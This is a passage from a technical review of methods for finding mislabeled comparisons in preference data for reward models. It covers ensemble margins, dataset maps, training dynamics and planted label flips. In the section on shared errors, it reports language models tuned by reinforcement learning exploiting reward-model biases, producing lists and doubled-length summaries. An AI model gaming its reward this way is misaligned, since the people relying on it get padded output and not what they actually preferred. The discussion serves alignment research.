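The drop from 95.6% to 16.4% is too large to be chance, so the mean margin does predict GPT-4's choices. Whether it also predicts annotators' mistakes depends on how independent GPT-4's preferences are of the reward models'. If both favor thorough answers, both will disagree with an annotator who sincerely preferred a brief one. Such an overlap is possible here because Wang and colleagues tuned their language model on conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people post their exchanges with ChatGPT, and they note that reward models often start from a model tuned in this way. If their reward models did, they had absorbed some of the style of OpenAI's models before they were trained on any preference labels.

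GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, nearly as often as the humans agreed with each other (93%), which gives some support to using it as a judge. However, Wang and colleagues report these rates for the evaluation of their tuned models. Human agreement there was far higher than the 63 to 73% that prompted concern about preference labels, so those judgments were probably easier than the contested ones in HH-RLHF.

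The retraining results don't show that the low-ranked labels are mistakes either, because sorting by margin would produce the same results even if nobody had made a mistake. Suppose three quarters of annotators sincerely prefer long answers and one quarter prefer short ones. The reward models learn to favor length, and the labels that favor short answers end up at the bottom of the ranking. A model trained only on those labels learns to prefer short answers, so it contradicts most of the validation set. A model trained on the same labels reversed learns to prefer long answers, so it agrees with most of the validation set.

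One of Wang and colleagues' results suggests that the reversed labels were not all random errors. The ordinary reward model predicted the original validation labels better than the models trained on corrected data did. They attribute this to overfitting to noise, but a model can't learn to predict random errors in comparisons it has never seen. If it does better on those comparisons, its training labels must contain a pattern that recurs in the validation set, such as a taste that many annotators shared and GPT-4 did not. Reversing some correct labels would also have reduced the corrected models' accuracy on the original labels. In either case, the correction removed some real information about what the annotators preferred.

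These groupings all use only the mean margin. The experiments support averaging over several models, but they don't test whether the spread improves the selection.

### Large margins from a single model

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached a related recommendation using only one reward model. They start from the premise that a single label is a poor estimate of how people divide on a comparison. Estimating an even split to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence would take 97 labels on the same comparison. They therefore asked which comparisons suffer least from having one label instead of many.

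With $p$ again the chance that an annotator prefers the chosen answer, the loss computed from the single label differs from the loss averaged over many annotators by $(1-p)\,m$. Lin and colleagues square this difference and average it over the dataset, which gives

$$\text{MSE} = \left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (E(p)-1)^2\right] \cdot E(m^2)$$

They conclude that the best training data have high values of $p$ that vary little from one comparison to the next. In the title's phrase "high and consistent", "consistent" refers to this low variation across comparisons, not to agreement between models.

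The theory supports only part of that conclusion, because it gives a reason to prefer large margins to moderate ones but no reason to discard near ties. The formula multiplies two averages as if $p$ and $m$ were unrelated, although the method estimates $p$ from $m$ through the logistic function. When $p$ depends on $m$ in this way, the squared difference for one comparison is zero at a tie, peaks at a margin of about 1.3 and then falls.

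The experiments make a better case for discarding them. Lin and colleagues ranked the comparisons in HH-RLHF by the absolute size of the margin and trained new reward models on the top 40 to 90%. They then tuned three language models with the results and had GPT-4 compare the answers with the chosen answers in the test set. The table gives each model's win rate with all the data and with the best-performing share:

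| Language model | All data | Largest margins | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% | 50% |

Random subsets didn't produce gains of this size. The figures somewhat overstate the gains because Lin and colleagues chose the best share of the data to keep after seeing the results, but filtering beat random selection at nearly every share they tried. Performance generally fell when they kept less than half the data, and they suspect that the model learned too simple a preference from the remaining comparisons. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the weak results from their highest tenth.

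Because the ranking ignores the sign, a margin of −4 counts the same as a margin of 4. The filter keeps the comparisons with the most negative margins, which Wang and colleagues considered mostly mislabeled, and removes those near zero. Its success shows that near ties add little to training or even harm it, but does not show that the method finds flipped labels.

Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 512 of the comparisons 12 times each. In the 20% with the largest margins, more than half received the same verdict all 12 times, and GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the labels. In the 20% with the smallest margins, fewer than 40% received a unanimous verdict. Margin size therefore gives some indication of how close two answers are. But repeated verdicts from one model measure that model's consistency, and a group of people could still disagree on a comparison where GPT-4 gave the same verdict every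 time.

### What the spread measures

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification in general, distinguishes an ensemble whose members are all uncertain from one whose members are each confident in different answers. In the first table, the near tie is an example of the first case and the split comparison is an example of the second. Converting each margin to a probability and averaging gives the chosen answer a 47.5% chance in both cases, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them.

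*AERO* (2026), which uses ensembles to decide which comparisons to send for labeling, separates the two cases with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that reaches one bit for a coin toss and zero for a certainty:

$$\text{disagreement} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j p_j\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j H(p_j)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The second is the average uncertainty within each model, which *AERO* treats as ambiguity in the comparison itself. Both example comparisons have a total uncertainty of almost exactly one bit. In the near tie, disagreement between the models accounts for only 0.005 bits of that total, and ambiguity accounts for the rest. In the split comparison, disagreement accounts for 0.58 bits.

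This disagreement reflects how little the models have learned about the comparison, and it shouldn't be confused with disagreement among people. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out the usual assumption, under which each answer has one true score and all the randomness lies in the label. Uncertainty about the score can then come only from the model's lack of knowledge. In the earlier case where 60% of people prefer answer A, ten models that had learned this perfectly would have a spread of zero, although the public is divided. (Some newer reward models predict a variance along with each score, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does.)

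An ensemble can represent human disagreement if its developers train it to do so. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles so that the share of models favoring an answer would match the share of annotators who do. They added models one at a time, fitting each to the gap between the annotators' votes and the ensemble's current split. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. That baseline is easy to beat because it in effect predicts a unanimous vote every time, and one well-calibrated reward model might beat it too. The method also needs several judgments of the same comparison, which most preference datasets lack. In an ordinary ensemble, every model learns from the same single label per comparison,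 and nothing in the training makes the models split as people would.

Disagreement among the models can still show when their averaged prediction is less reliable. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate parts of UltraFeedback that shared no prompts. A language model had relabeled all the comparisons, and the researchers treated its choices as correct. They measured disagreement as the variance of the five predicted probabilities on 37,614 new comparisons. The averaged prediction was right for 92.0% of the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had a higher variance than a randomly chosen right one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

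Those accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of what the variance could add to flagging. Suppose someone reversed 10% of the labels at random and then flagged every comparison where the ensemble contradicted the label:

| Comparisons checked | Ensemble accuracy | Share of flags that mark a flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-variance tenth | 92.0% | 56% |
| All | 75.7% | 26% |
| Highest-variance tenth | 59.4% | 14% |

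Limiting the flags to the lowest-variance tenth would double their precision but find only about 9% of all the flips. These figures are estimates, not experimental results, and part of the gain in precision may come from margin size. When all five models have large margins with the same sign, their probabilities are all close to 0 or all close to 1, so the variance is small even if the margins differ. Formenti and colleagues also defined errors by one language model's preferences, so their results don't show that the variance predicts departures from human judgment.

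### Errors that all the models share

The spread can reveal only those errors that differ from model to model. Suppose each model's margin is off by an error with standard deviation 1, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation $\rho$. The typical error of the mean margin and the typical spread are then

$$\text{error of the mean} = \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}, \qquad \text{spread} = \sqrt{(1-\rho)\,\frac{M-1}{M}}$$

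Averaging ten models with independent errors reduces the error from 1 to 0.32. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 0.91, while the spread among the models is 0.42. Judged by their spread, the models look more than twice as accurate as they are. Adding more models barely helps, because the error of the mean can't fall below $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then turned each one into a reward model five times with further seeds. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. But when selecting the best of 16 answers, two reward models built on different pretrained models made different choices more than half the time. Reward models built on the same pretrained model were more alike and tended to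 overrate the same answers.

Ensembles of five reward models worked better when each member came from a different pretrained model. In one summarization test, the summaries such an ensemble selected beat the untuned model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model on average.

But even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared errors. About 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data were formatted as lists, but after reinforcement learning with the ensemble, roughly half of the language model's answers were. Three of the five members produced a similar increase when used alone. Summaries doubled in length, although the chosen summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became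 short and lost many of their numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

They tested the answers of tuned models, not the labels in a dataset. A dataset's answers are closer to the reward models' training data, so applying the result to flags is an inference. A small spread shows that the models learned the same thing, but they may have learned the same mistake. If all the members overrate lists, a comparison in which the annotator correctly preferred a plain paragraph to a padded list may get a negative mean margin with a small spread, as a flipped label would.

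Formenti and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and one of their results suggests how large it is. They trained language models to write pairs of answers on which the five preference models would disagree, then checked the ensemble's verdicts against their artificial judge. The third of the pairs with the most disagreement contained 49% of the ensemble's errors, and the rest were in pairs where disagreement was not unusually high.

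Wang and colleagues' ten models are more alike than those in any ensemble from these two studies, because they shared a base model and all labels, and differed only in training order. Formenti and colleagues trained each model on a separate fifth of the comparisons, which creates more variety and provides held-out margins but gives each model less data. As with cross-fitting, errors that recur throughout the dataset will still be in every model's training data.

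## What do loss trajectories and dataset maps show that a final margin does not?

Margins saved during training can reveal a wrong label that the final margin doesn't show because the model has memorized it. The model may have scored the rejected response above the chosen one for most of the run. A comparison's loss or margin over the course of training is called its training dynamics, and recording it takes a single run, whereas cross-fitting needs several.

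### Why a model should learn contradictory labels late

Suppose each of 100 comparisons pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, and one of the labels is flipped. During training, 99 comparisons push the model toward correct answers and one pushes it away. Each push has gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the comparison's margin. At the start every margin is zero and every weight is 0.5, so the correct labels push with a total weight of 49.5 against 0.5. The model learns to prefer correct answers, and the flipped comparison's margin falls even though its own gradient pushes it up.

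As the margins of the correct labels grow, their weights shrink. When correct answers lead by 4.6 points, each correct label has a weight of only 0.01, so the 99 correct labels together weigh 0.99, the same as the one flipped label. The general preference for correct answers then stops growing, and the model can reduce its loss further only by memorizing the flipped comparison. It does this by learning to prefer the wrong answer when it sees some detail specific to that comparison, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. In this account, memorization therefore happens late in training.

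Researchers who work on noisy labels rely on this order, which they call the small-loss hypothesis. *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as the idea that examples with a low loss early in training are more likely to have correct labels.

### The statistics, computed for three comparisons

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) introduced the best-known summary of a trajectory, originally for text classifiers. It uses the probability that the model gives the recorded label after each epoch, an epoch being one full pass through the training data. For a preference comparison with margin $m_t$ after epoch $t$, that probability is $p_t = \sigma(m_t)$, and over $T$ epochs

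$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_t - \text{confidence}\right)^2}$$

Correctness is the share of epochs in which the model agrees with the label, which for a comparison means a positive margin. A dataset map plots confidence on the vertical axis and variability on the horizontal axis. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Examples with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and labeling errors tend to be concentrated in this group.

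*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) averages margins instead of probabilities. In a classifier, the margin is the score of the assigned class minus the highest score of any other class. A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so its area under the margin is the average reward margin over the epochs. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts forgetting events, in which a model goes from classifying an example correctly to classifying it wrongly. A comparison is forgotten when its margin turns from positive to negative.

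The following three invented comparisons all end with the same margin:

| | Learned early | Unstable | Learned late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin after epoch 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Margin after epoch 2 | 1.4 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Margin after epoch 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Margin after epoch 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Confidence | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Variability | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Correctness | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
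| Area under the margin | 1.35 | 0.50 | −0.65 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the fourth epoch each comparison has a loss of 0.20, so no cutoff on the final margin can separate them. Confidence, correctness and the area under the margin all identify the comparison that the model learned late. The forgetting count does not, because the model learned that label in the last epoch and had no time to forget it. Its count is therefore zero, the same as for the comparison learned early.

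The late comparison looks ambiguous on the map because its jump in the last epoch gives it the highest variability of the three. If the record stopped after three epochs, its confidence would be 0.22 and its variability 0.11, and it would look hard to learn. A developer who searches only the hard-to-learn region will therefore miss flipped labels that the model has had time to memorize. Pleiss and colleagues avoid this by recording margins only until the first scheduled drop in the learning rate, roughly halfway through a normal run, before the network memorizes difficult examples.

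Averaging over epochs also makes the measurement more stable. When Pleiss and colleagues mislabeled 40% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the margins of a correctly labeled image and a mislabeled one crossed several times during training, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. Rankings by area under the margin were nearly the same across different network designs, with a rank correlation of 98%.

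Implicit margins in DPO may stay small. If they all lie between −0.2 and 0.2, every confidence lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and the points on the dataset map fall in a narrow band. Unlike confidence, the average margin across epochs has no upper limit, but the wider margins of the last epochs can dominate it. Dividing each epoch's margins by their spread across the dataset, as Luo and colleagues do for a single cutoff, would give the epochs more equal weight.

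The method for choosing a cutoff is harder to apply to preference comparisons. Pleiss and colleagues move a random sample of images into an invented extra class, so every image in the sample is certain to be mislabeled. They then flag any image whose area under the margin is below the sample's 99th percentile. A preference comparison has only two possible labels, so there is no extra class to add. The nearest equivalent is to reverse a random sample of labels, but this corrects any that were already wrong, and reversing a near tie produces a label about as good as the old one. The sample would then include some correct labels, which would raise its 99th percentile and set the cutoff too high.

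### Testing the premise

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after replacing 20 to 80% of the labels with random wrong digits. After five epochs, the network still gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabeled images when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. It gave the wrong recorded label for no more than 3%. It had memorized a tenth of the wrong labels after 10 to 12 epochs and half of them after 18 to 23. Accuracy on new images peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorization began. With 40% wrong labels, it then fell from 97% to 66% by the end of the run.

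Liu and Lu (2026) found the reverse order in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained networks on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113, using data in which a fixed share of the answers was wrong. In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly faster than accuracy on the correct ones. This held across several training algorithms and very different network sizes, and the gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong.

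Liu and Lu saw a similar order on MNIST, where general patterns are easy to find, so the result does not seem specific to arithmetic. Networks often memorize arithmetic tables long before they discover the rule, and until then a wrong label has no general pattern to contradict. Liu and Lu attribute the order to full-batch training, in which each step uses the gradient of the whole dataset. Under those conditions, a wrong label can receive a larger training signal than a correct one. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ in preference training also tends to give wrong labels a larger signal. In the example of the 100 comparisons, the model follows the correct labels at first only because their gradients reinforce each other, and Liu and Lu's result suggests that this need not happen in every kind of training.

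Baygorrea and Gomes's setup is the closer match in batch size, because developers train reward models on small batches. It is otherwise very different, since their network was small, started from random weights and chose among ten digits, whereas a reward model starts from a large pretrained language model and chooses between two answers.

The number of possible labels strongly affects how far the true class leads the others. If 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong at random, the true class still holds 60% of the labels and each wrong class only about 4%. A model that matched those frequencies would put the true class ahead of any other by about 2.6 logits. With only two verdicts, every wrong label goes to the same alternative, and the lead falls to 0.41. Pleiss and colleagues tested a similar condition by always giving mislabeled images the label of one neighboring class. Their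 method still worked well when 20% of labels were wrong, but it missed many of the mislabeled images at 30% and 40%. With random errors, precision and recall had both been at least 90% at high error rates. Preference labels, with their large share of contradictions, probably resemble the harder condition.

A forgetting count will also include many events on correctly labeled examples if it covers the phase when the model begins to fit mislabeled ones. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, tracked how steadily an image classifier predicted each training label. When the classifier began to fit mislabeled images, its predictions on correctly labeled ones became unstable too, and fewer than half of those kept a correct prediction for eight consecutive epochs.

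Yuan and colleagues use the instability to decide when to stop training. They count the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the last check. The count falls while the model learns general patterns and rises once it starts to fit wrong labels, so they stop at the first minimum. A reward model developer could count the margins that changed sign and stop recording margins at the same point, though margins near zero will often change sign anyway.

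### What remains of a trajectory in one to three epochs

Developers often train reward models for one to three epochs, and the small networks above had barely begun to memorize anything after ten. Large pretrained models evidently memorize much faster. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes reward models that memorized so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. The developers therefore trained for a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then moved on to about 350,000 better ones. In large models, the useful early phase may be over within an epoch.

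Margins can be checked more often, but this adds computation. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) built its dataset maps by scoring all 60,000 training examples every half epoch. Scoring the whole dataset once takes roughly a third of the computation of a training epoch, so four checks per epoch would more than double the run's total computation.

Checks within the first epoch, unlike checks after full epochs, can come when the model has trained on only some of the comparisons, so a comparison's confidence depends partly on its place in the training order. Suppose the developer scores every comparison after each quarter of the epoch. A comparison trained on in the first quarter gets four same-data margins, while one trained on in the last quarter gets three held-out margins and one same-data margin. If both labels are flipped, the last-quarter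 comparison will tend to have lower confidence merely because the model trained on it later.

Any margin computed before the model trains on a comparison is a held-out margin, so it doesn't require cross-fitting. How far the margin rises after the model trains on that comparison, beyond the general drift in margins, roughly indicates how much the model memorized it. Counterfactual memorization measures this directly by comparing models trained with and without an example. This helps little for comparisons at the start of the epoch, because their only held-out margins come from a model that has hardly learned anything. A second run with the comparisons in a different order would help.

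Some studies of noisy preferences avoid the issue by training for much longer than developers do. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reversed labels in three preference datasets and trained for up to 600 epochs, stopping after 30 without improvement. Such long runs give a model ample time to learn before it memorizes, so a statistic that separates flipped labels there could still fail when training lasts a single epoch.

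### A map of answer quality

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a dataset map to preference data. The vertical axis shows the average score of the answers to a prompt, and the horizontal axis shows the variance of those scores. The scores come from a language model acting as judge, from a reward model, or from each answer's similarity to a reference answer by GPT-4o. Unlike the axes of the usual dataset map, these do not depend on the preference labels or on a training run.

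For two answers with scores $a$ and $b$, the variance is $(a-b)^2/4$. The horizontal axis therefore ranks comparisons by the size of the margin and drops its sign, which could contradict a label. The vertical axis shows whether two answers with similar scores are both good or both bad, which the margin does not show.

The researchers designed the map mainly to choose training data. They set aside the third of UltraFeedback with the highest variance and split the rest into a high-average and a low-average group. Then they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each group with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't use the starting model's probabilities. On AlpacaEval, a public test scored by a language model, the high-average group had a win rate of 25.2%, against 17.5% for the full dataset and about 5% for a random third. With DPO, the same group did about as well as the full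 dataset (17.7% against 18.2%). On a dataset of human-labeled pairs, all the differences were small.

Lee and colleagues, in a version revised in July 2026, use a separate statistic to find wrong labels: the cosine similarity between an item's recorded ratings and the new scores of its answers. A low value marks a suspect label. In one suspect item, the prompt asks for only the name of the person who sings a certain song in the film *Overboard*. UltraFeedback's rating was 2.75 for the answer that gave only the right name and 3.25 for one that named Cher.

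That is a real error, but the statistic is a poor measure of whether two rankings agree. The item's four ratings are 3.25, 2.75, 3.0 and 2.5, and the new scores are 0.22, 1.0, 0.08 and 0.11, which gives a similarity of 0.67. Even if the ratings and new scores ranked the answers identically, the similarity would be only 0.74, because the ratings are nearly equal while the scores vary widely. Four answers with new scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 and the same ratings in exactly the reverse order would have a similarity of 0.99. A low similarity mostly marks prompts whose answers have very unequal scores, which may partly explain why Lee and colleagues found many of their suspect items in the high-variance region.

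No human checked the suspect labels, so the method's precision is unknown. Lee and colleagues tested the method by training on the 1% of items with the lowest similarity and the 1% with the highest, using either the original ratings or the new scores as labels. The table gives win rates on two public tests, on which the untuned model scored 27.8% and 23.4%.

| Training method and items | MT-Bench, original labels | MT-Bench, new labels | Evol-Instruct, original labels | Evol-Instruct, new labels |
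|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, lowest similarity | 25.6% | 28.8% | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| DPO, highest similarity | 30.3% | 29.4% | 25.5% | 24.8% |
| SimPO, lowest similarity | 30.9% | 28.1% | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| SimPO, highest similarity | 30.0% | 28.1% | 22.9% | 24.5% |

The DPO rows fit the claim that the suspect labels are worse, since new labels helped only the suspect items. The SimPO rows don't fit it, because new labels for the suspect items lowered the win rate on MT-Bench, and on Evol-Instruct new labels helped the trusted items slightly more than the suspect ones. Most of these differences could also be due to chance. In other training runs repeated with three random seeds, MT-Bench win rates had standard deviations of up to 2.8 points.

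In its one direct measurement of training dynamics on preference data, the paper tracks how often the model agreed with the labels, and by what margin, in each region during SimPO training. Agreement started high and stayed high in the high-variance region, started low and rose steadily in the high-average region, and improved little in the low-average region. This fits the rapid fall in loss that Wang and colleagues saw on their largest-margin comparisons.

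Both results describe groups of comparisons, not individual ones, and neither group curve separates right labels from wrong ones. They show that a model learns a label slowly when the two answers are close in quality. In Lee and colleagues' SimPO runs, the group whose agreement started low and rose was the most useful for training, which is a reason to be cautious about filtering comparisons by the order in which a model learns them.

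### Flipped labels and rare correct ones in the same region

A low average margin means that most of what the model learned from other comparisons contradicts the label. This can happen because the label is flipped, or because the label is correct but the comparison is unusual. Suppose the more detailed answer is rightly chosen in most of a dataset, but a few prompts, like the question about the song, ask only for a name. The model first learns to favor detail, so it contradicts the correct labels on those few prompts for as long as it would contradict flipped ones. Maps of reward models have exposed length bias through cases like these. If there are enough similar prompts, the model learns the exception as a rule and their margins rise together, but if there are only two or three, it has to memorize them one by one, as it does errors.

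Pleiss and colleagues describe the same problem with images. The correct label for a dog of an uncommon breed is hard to learn because few other images support it. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, they mislabeled 40% of the images and found that up to 40% of the correctly labeled ones also had a negative average margin. At the upper end, a cutoff at zero would flag 24 correctly labeled images in every 100. Even if it also caught all 40 mislabeled images, more than a third of its 64 flags would be false.

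The shape of the trajectory doesn't always separate the two cases either. Cardinale and colleagues looked for misplaced markers on the joints of premature babies in video images. In their earlier work, loss was high and unstable for misplaced markers but also for correct markers on blurred or hidden joints, which kept precision low. They got better results with a model that predicts which joint a marked spot shows, rather than where a joint is, so that a misplaced marker conflicts with the visible evidence. On errors they had planted, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 91.9%. For preference data, a similar change might be to check an answer against a fact or an explicit instruction in the prompt. This could confirm the singer's name but couldn't settle a question of taste.

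Random label flips and honest disagreement among people can produce exactly the same labels, a problem that also limits agreement rates. A model trained in the same way on the same labels has the same loss trajectories, so no statistic computed from those trajectories can distinguish errors from disagreement in such cases.

*CleanRM* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that error rates are generally impossible to determine from noisy feedback alone, and assumes that the developer also has a small set of clean labels. Those labels could calibrate a dataset map too. If trusted annotators relabeled 200 randomly chosen comparisons from the hard-to-learn region, the share of labels they rejected would be within about seven percentage points of the share they would reject in the whole region.

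## How many deliberately planted flips do the flags recover?

An ordinary preference dataset records only what each annotator clicked, so nobody knows which labels are flipped. To test a flagging method, researchers plant flips by reversing some labels and listing which ones they reversed. They then compare the method's flags with the list to calculate recall and precision.

The list of planted flips matches the set of wrong labels only if every original label was correct. Suppose 10% of the labels were already wrong and the researchers reverse a random 20%. A tenth of the reversals then correct a wrong label, and another 8% of the dataset is wrong but not on the list. A method that flagged exactly the wrong labels would have 90% recall and 69% precision when scored against the list.

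Which labels are reversed affects the results much more. Flips may be planted at random, on close comparisons, on clear ones, or on comparisons with a particular feature, such as a difference in length. A method that recovers nearly all flips of one kind can miss another kind entirely.

### The estimate that 20 to 40% of labels are noisy

Papers on noisy preferences often start from the estimate that 20 to 40% of labels are noisy. A common source is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected published rates of disagreement between labels and a reference judgment. The rates were 19 to 37% for crowd workers, 15 to 41% for language models used as labelers, and 21 to 37% for reward models.

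These are disagreement rates, so they include close calls and differences of taste. Simulations in the same paper suggest how much of the disagreement those may explain. Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its rankings as the truth. One of their simulated labelers picked answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the gold margins, after dividing each margin by a temperature. At a temperature of 1, the labeler follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and makes no mistakes. By interpolation from their published settings, such a labeler would disagree with the gold ranking on about 21% of summary comparisons and 29% of comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. If the gold margins are calibrated, labels without mistakes would therefore count as 20 to 30% noisy.

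The paper is also the source of the much-quoted figure that ten more percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Gao and colleagues tuned a small language model with DPO on labels with 5 to 50% noise, then had the gold model compare its answers with those of the starting model. Losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only above 40% noise. Below 30%, ten more points of noise reduced the win rate by less than ten points, and even at 45% noise the tuned model won more than half the time.

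They planted three types of noise. The first column of results below is for uniform flips, the second for the Bradley-Terry labeler, and the third for a labeler that adds random errors to the gold scores. The entries are the chance of a flip, calculated from their settings for 20% noise on summaries:

| Gold margin | Uniform | Bradley-Terry labeler | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 36% | 41% |
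| 4 | 20% | 1% | 3% |

At equal rates, the three types of noise did about equal damage, but filtering didn't help equally against them. Gao and colleagues converted each gold margin to a confidence and trained only on comparisons above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the data but still raised win rates consistently for the two types that concentrate on close comparisons. It didn't help against uniform flips. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and lowered win rates for every type.

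The failure on uniform flips is weak evidence against reward margins in general. Every noisy label contradicts the gold model by definition, so a filter that used the sign of the same margins would have caught every flip. A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, so the filter must have used only the size of the margin, as Lin and colleagues' filter did. Such a filter removes near ties, including the flips concentrated among them, but leaves the share of uniform flips unchanged.

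### Uniform flips

Most experiments reverse labels at random. A calculation shows how well any method could do on such flips with one label per comparison. Suppose the share of people who prefer a given answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across comparisons. Two annotators would then agree two thirds of the time, which is within the measured range of 63 to 73%. If a perfect reward model flags every label to which it gives a probability below $\tau$, then

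$$\text{recall} = 1-(1-\tau)^2, \qquad \text{share of correct labels flagged} = \tau^2$$

A margin cutoff of zero corresponds to $\tau = 0.5$, so it catches 75% of the flips and flags 25% of the correct labels. If 10% of labels are flipped, 25% of the flagged labels are flips. A randomly chosen flipped label looks more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one 83% of the time. The perfect model does no better because the correct labels include many sincere minority choices.

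In their test on a real language model, Luo and colleagues recovered about 30% of the flips planted in UltraFeedback. The table compares their precision with that of the perfect model at a recall of 30%:

| Flip rate | Language model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 56% |
| 20% | 40% | 74% |
| 30% | 50% | 83% |

The comparison is rough because UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 and may be more consistent than human labels. But it suggests that better margins could make flags on uniform flips considerably more precise, though a substantial share would still be false.

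In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the DPO loss itself makes flips hard to find. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to another and 30% of labels are flipped. The model that best fits the recorded labels gives the preferred answer a probability of 54%, so it assigns 54% to a correct label and 46% to a flipped one. If its estimates are off by just over four points, it may rank a flipped label as more plausible than a correct one.

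Their method adds a second term to the loss, $\sigma(-m)$, the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. The term is linear in that probability, so randomly flipping fewer than half the labels makes its slope shallower but doesn't move its minimum. However, the minimum is at certainty, so the term trains the model to treat a 60–40 preference as unanimous. Liang and colleagues keep a small share of the DPO loss partly to reduce this effect.

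The combined loss also changes how much weight each comparison gets in the gradient. Under DPO, the weight keeps rising as the margin falls. Under the combined loss, with the setting used in most of the experiments, it peaks close to a margin of zero and falls to a quarter of the peak for the most strongly contradicted labels, which weakens the push to memorize them. After a round of training, the method drops the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss and trains again. For the prompt of each dropped comparison, it also generates new answers, pairs them with the old answers, which it treats as rejected, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data.

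Liang and colleagues tested the filter with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on summary comparisons. Planted flips made up 60% of the fifth of comparisons with the highest loss when they used the new loss, and about 34% when they used the DPO loss. Their experiments planted flips in either 20% or 40% of labels. At 20%, recall would be 60% for the new loss and 34% for DPO. At 40%, recall would be 30% and 17%, and flags based on the DPO loss would be less precise than flags placed at random.

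For any given model, both losses always rise as the margin falls, so they rank the comparisons identically, and applying the new formula to an existing DPO model would produce the same flags. The improvement must therefore come from training with the new loss, which produces a model whose margins better separate flipped comparisons from the rest.

The two studies found different effects from longer training. Liang and colleagues found that the DPO losses of flipped and correct labels became more alike in the second epoch, while Luo and colleagues' precision rose from 17–42% after one epoch to 24–50% after two. A difference in measurement may explain part of the discrepancy. Liang and colleagues computed second-epoch margins relative to the model after the first epoch, which leaves out everything learned in the first. Luo and colleagues also used a stricter cutoff in the two-epoch runs, which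 would raise precision by itself.

### Flagging by perplexity

Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, use a different statistic, although it is closely related to the implicit margin. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and its logarithm is the average negative log-probability per token. Their method, PerpCorrect, computes

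$$D = \log \text{PPL}(x, y_c) - \log \text{PPL}(x, y_r)$$

A high $D$ means the chosen answer has higher perplexity under the model than the rejected one, so the label is suspect. Unlike the implicit margin, $D$ is averaged over tokens and is not measured relative to a starting model.

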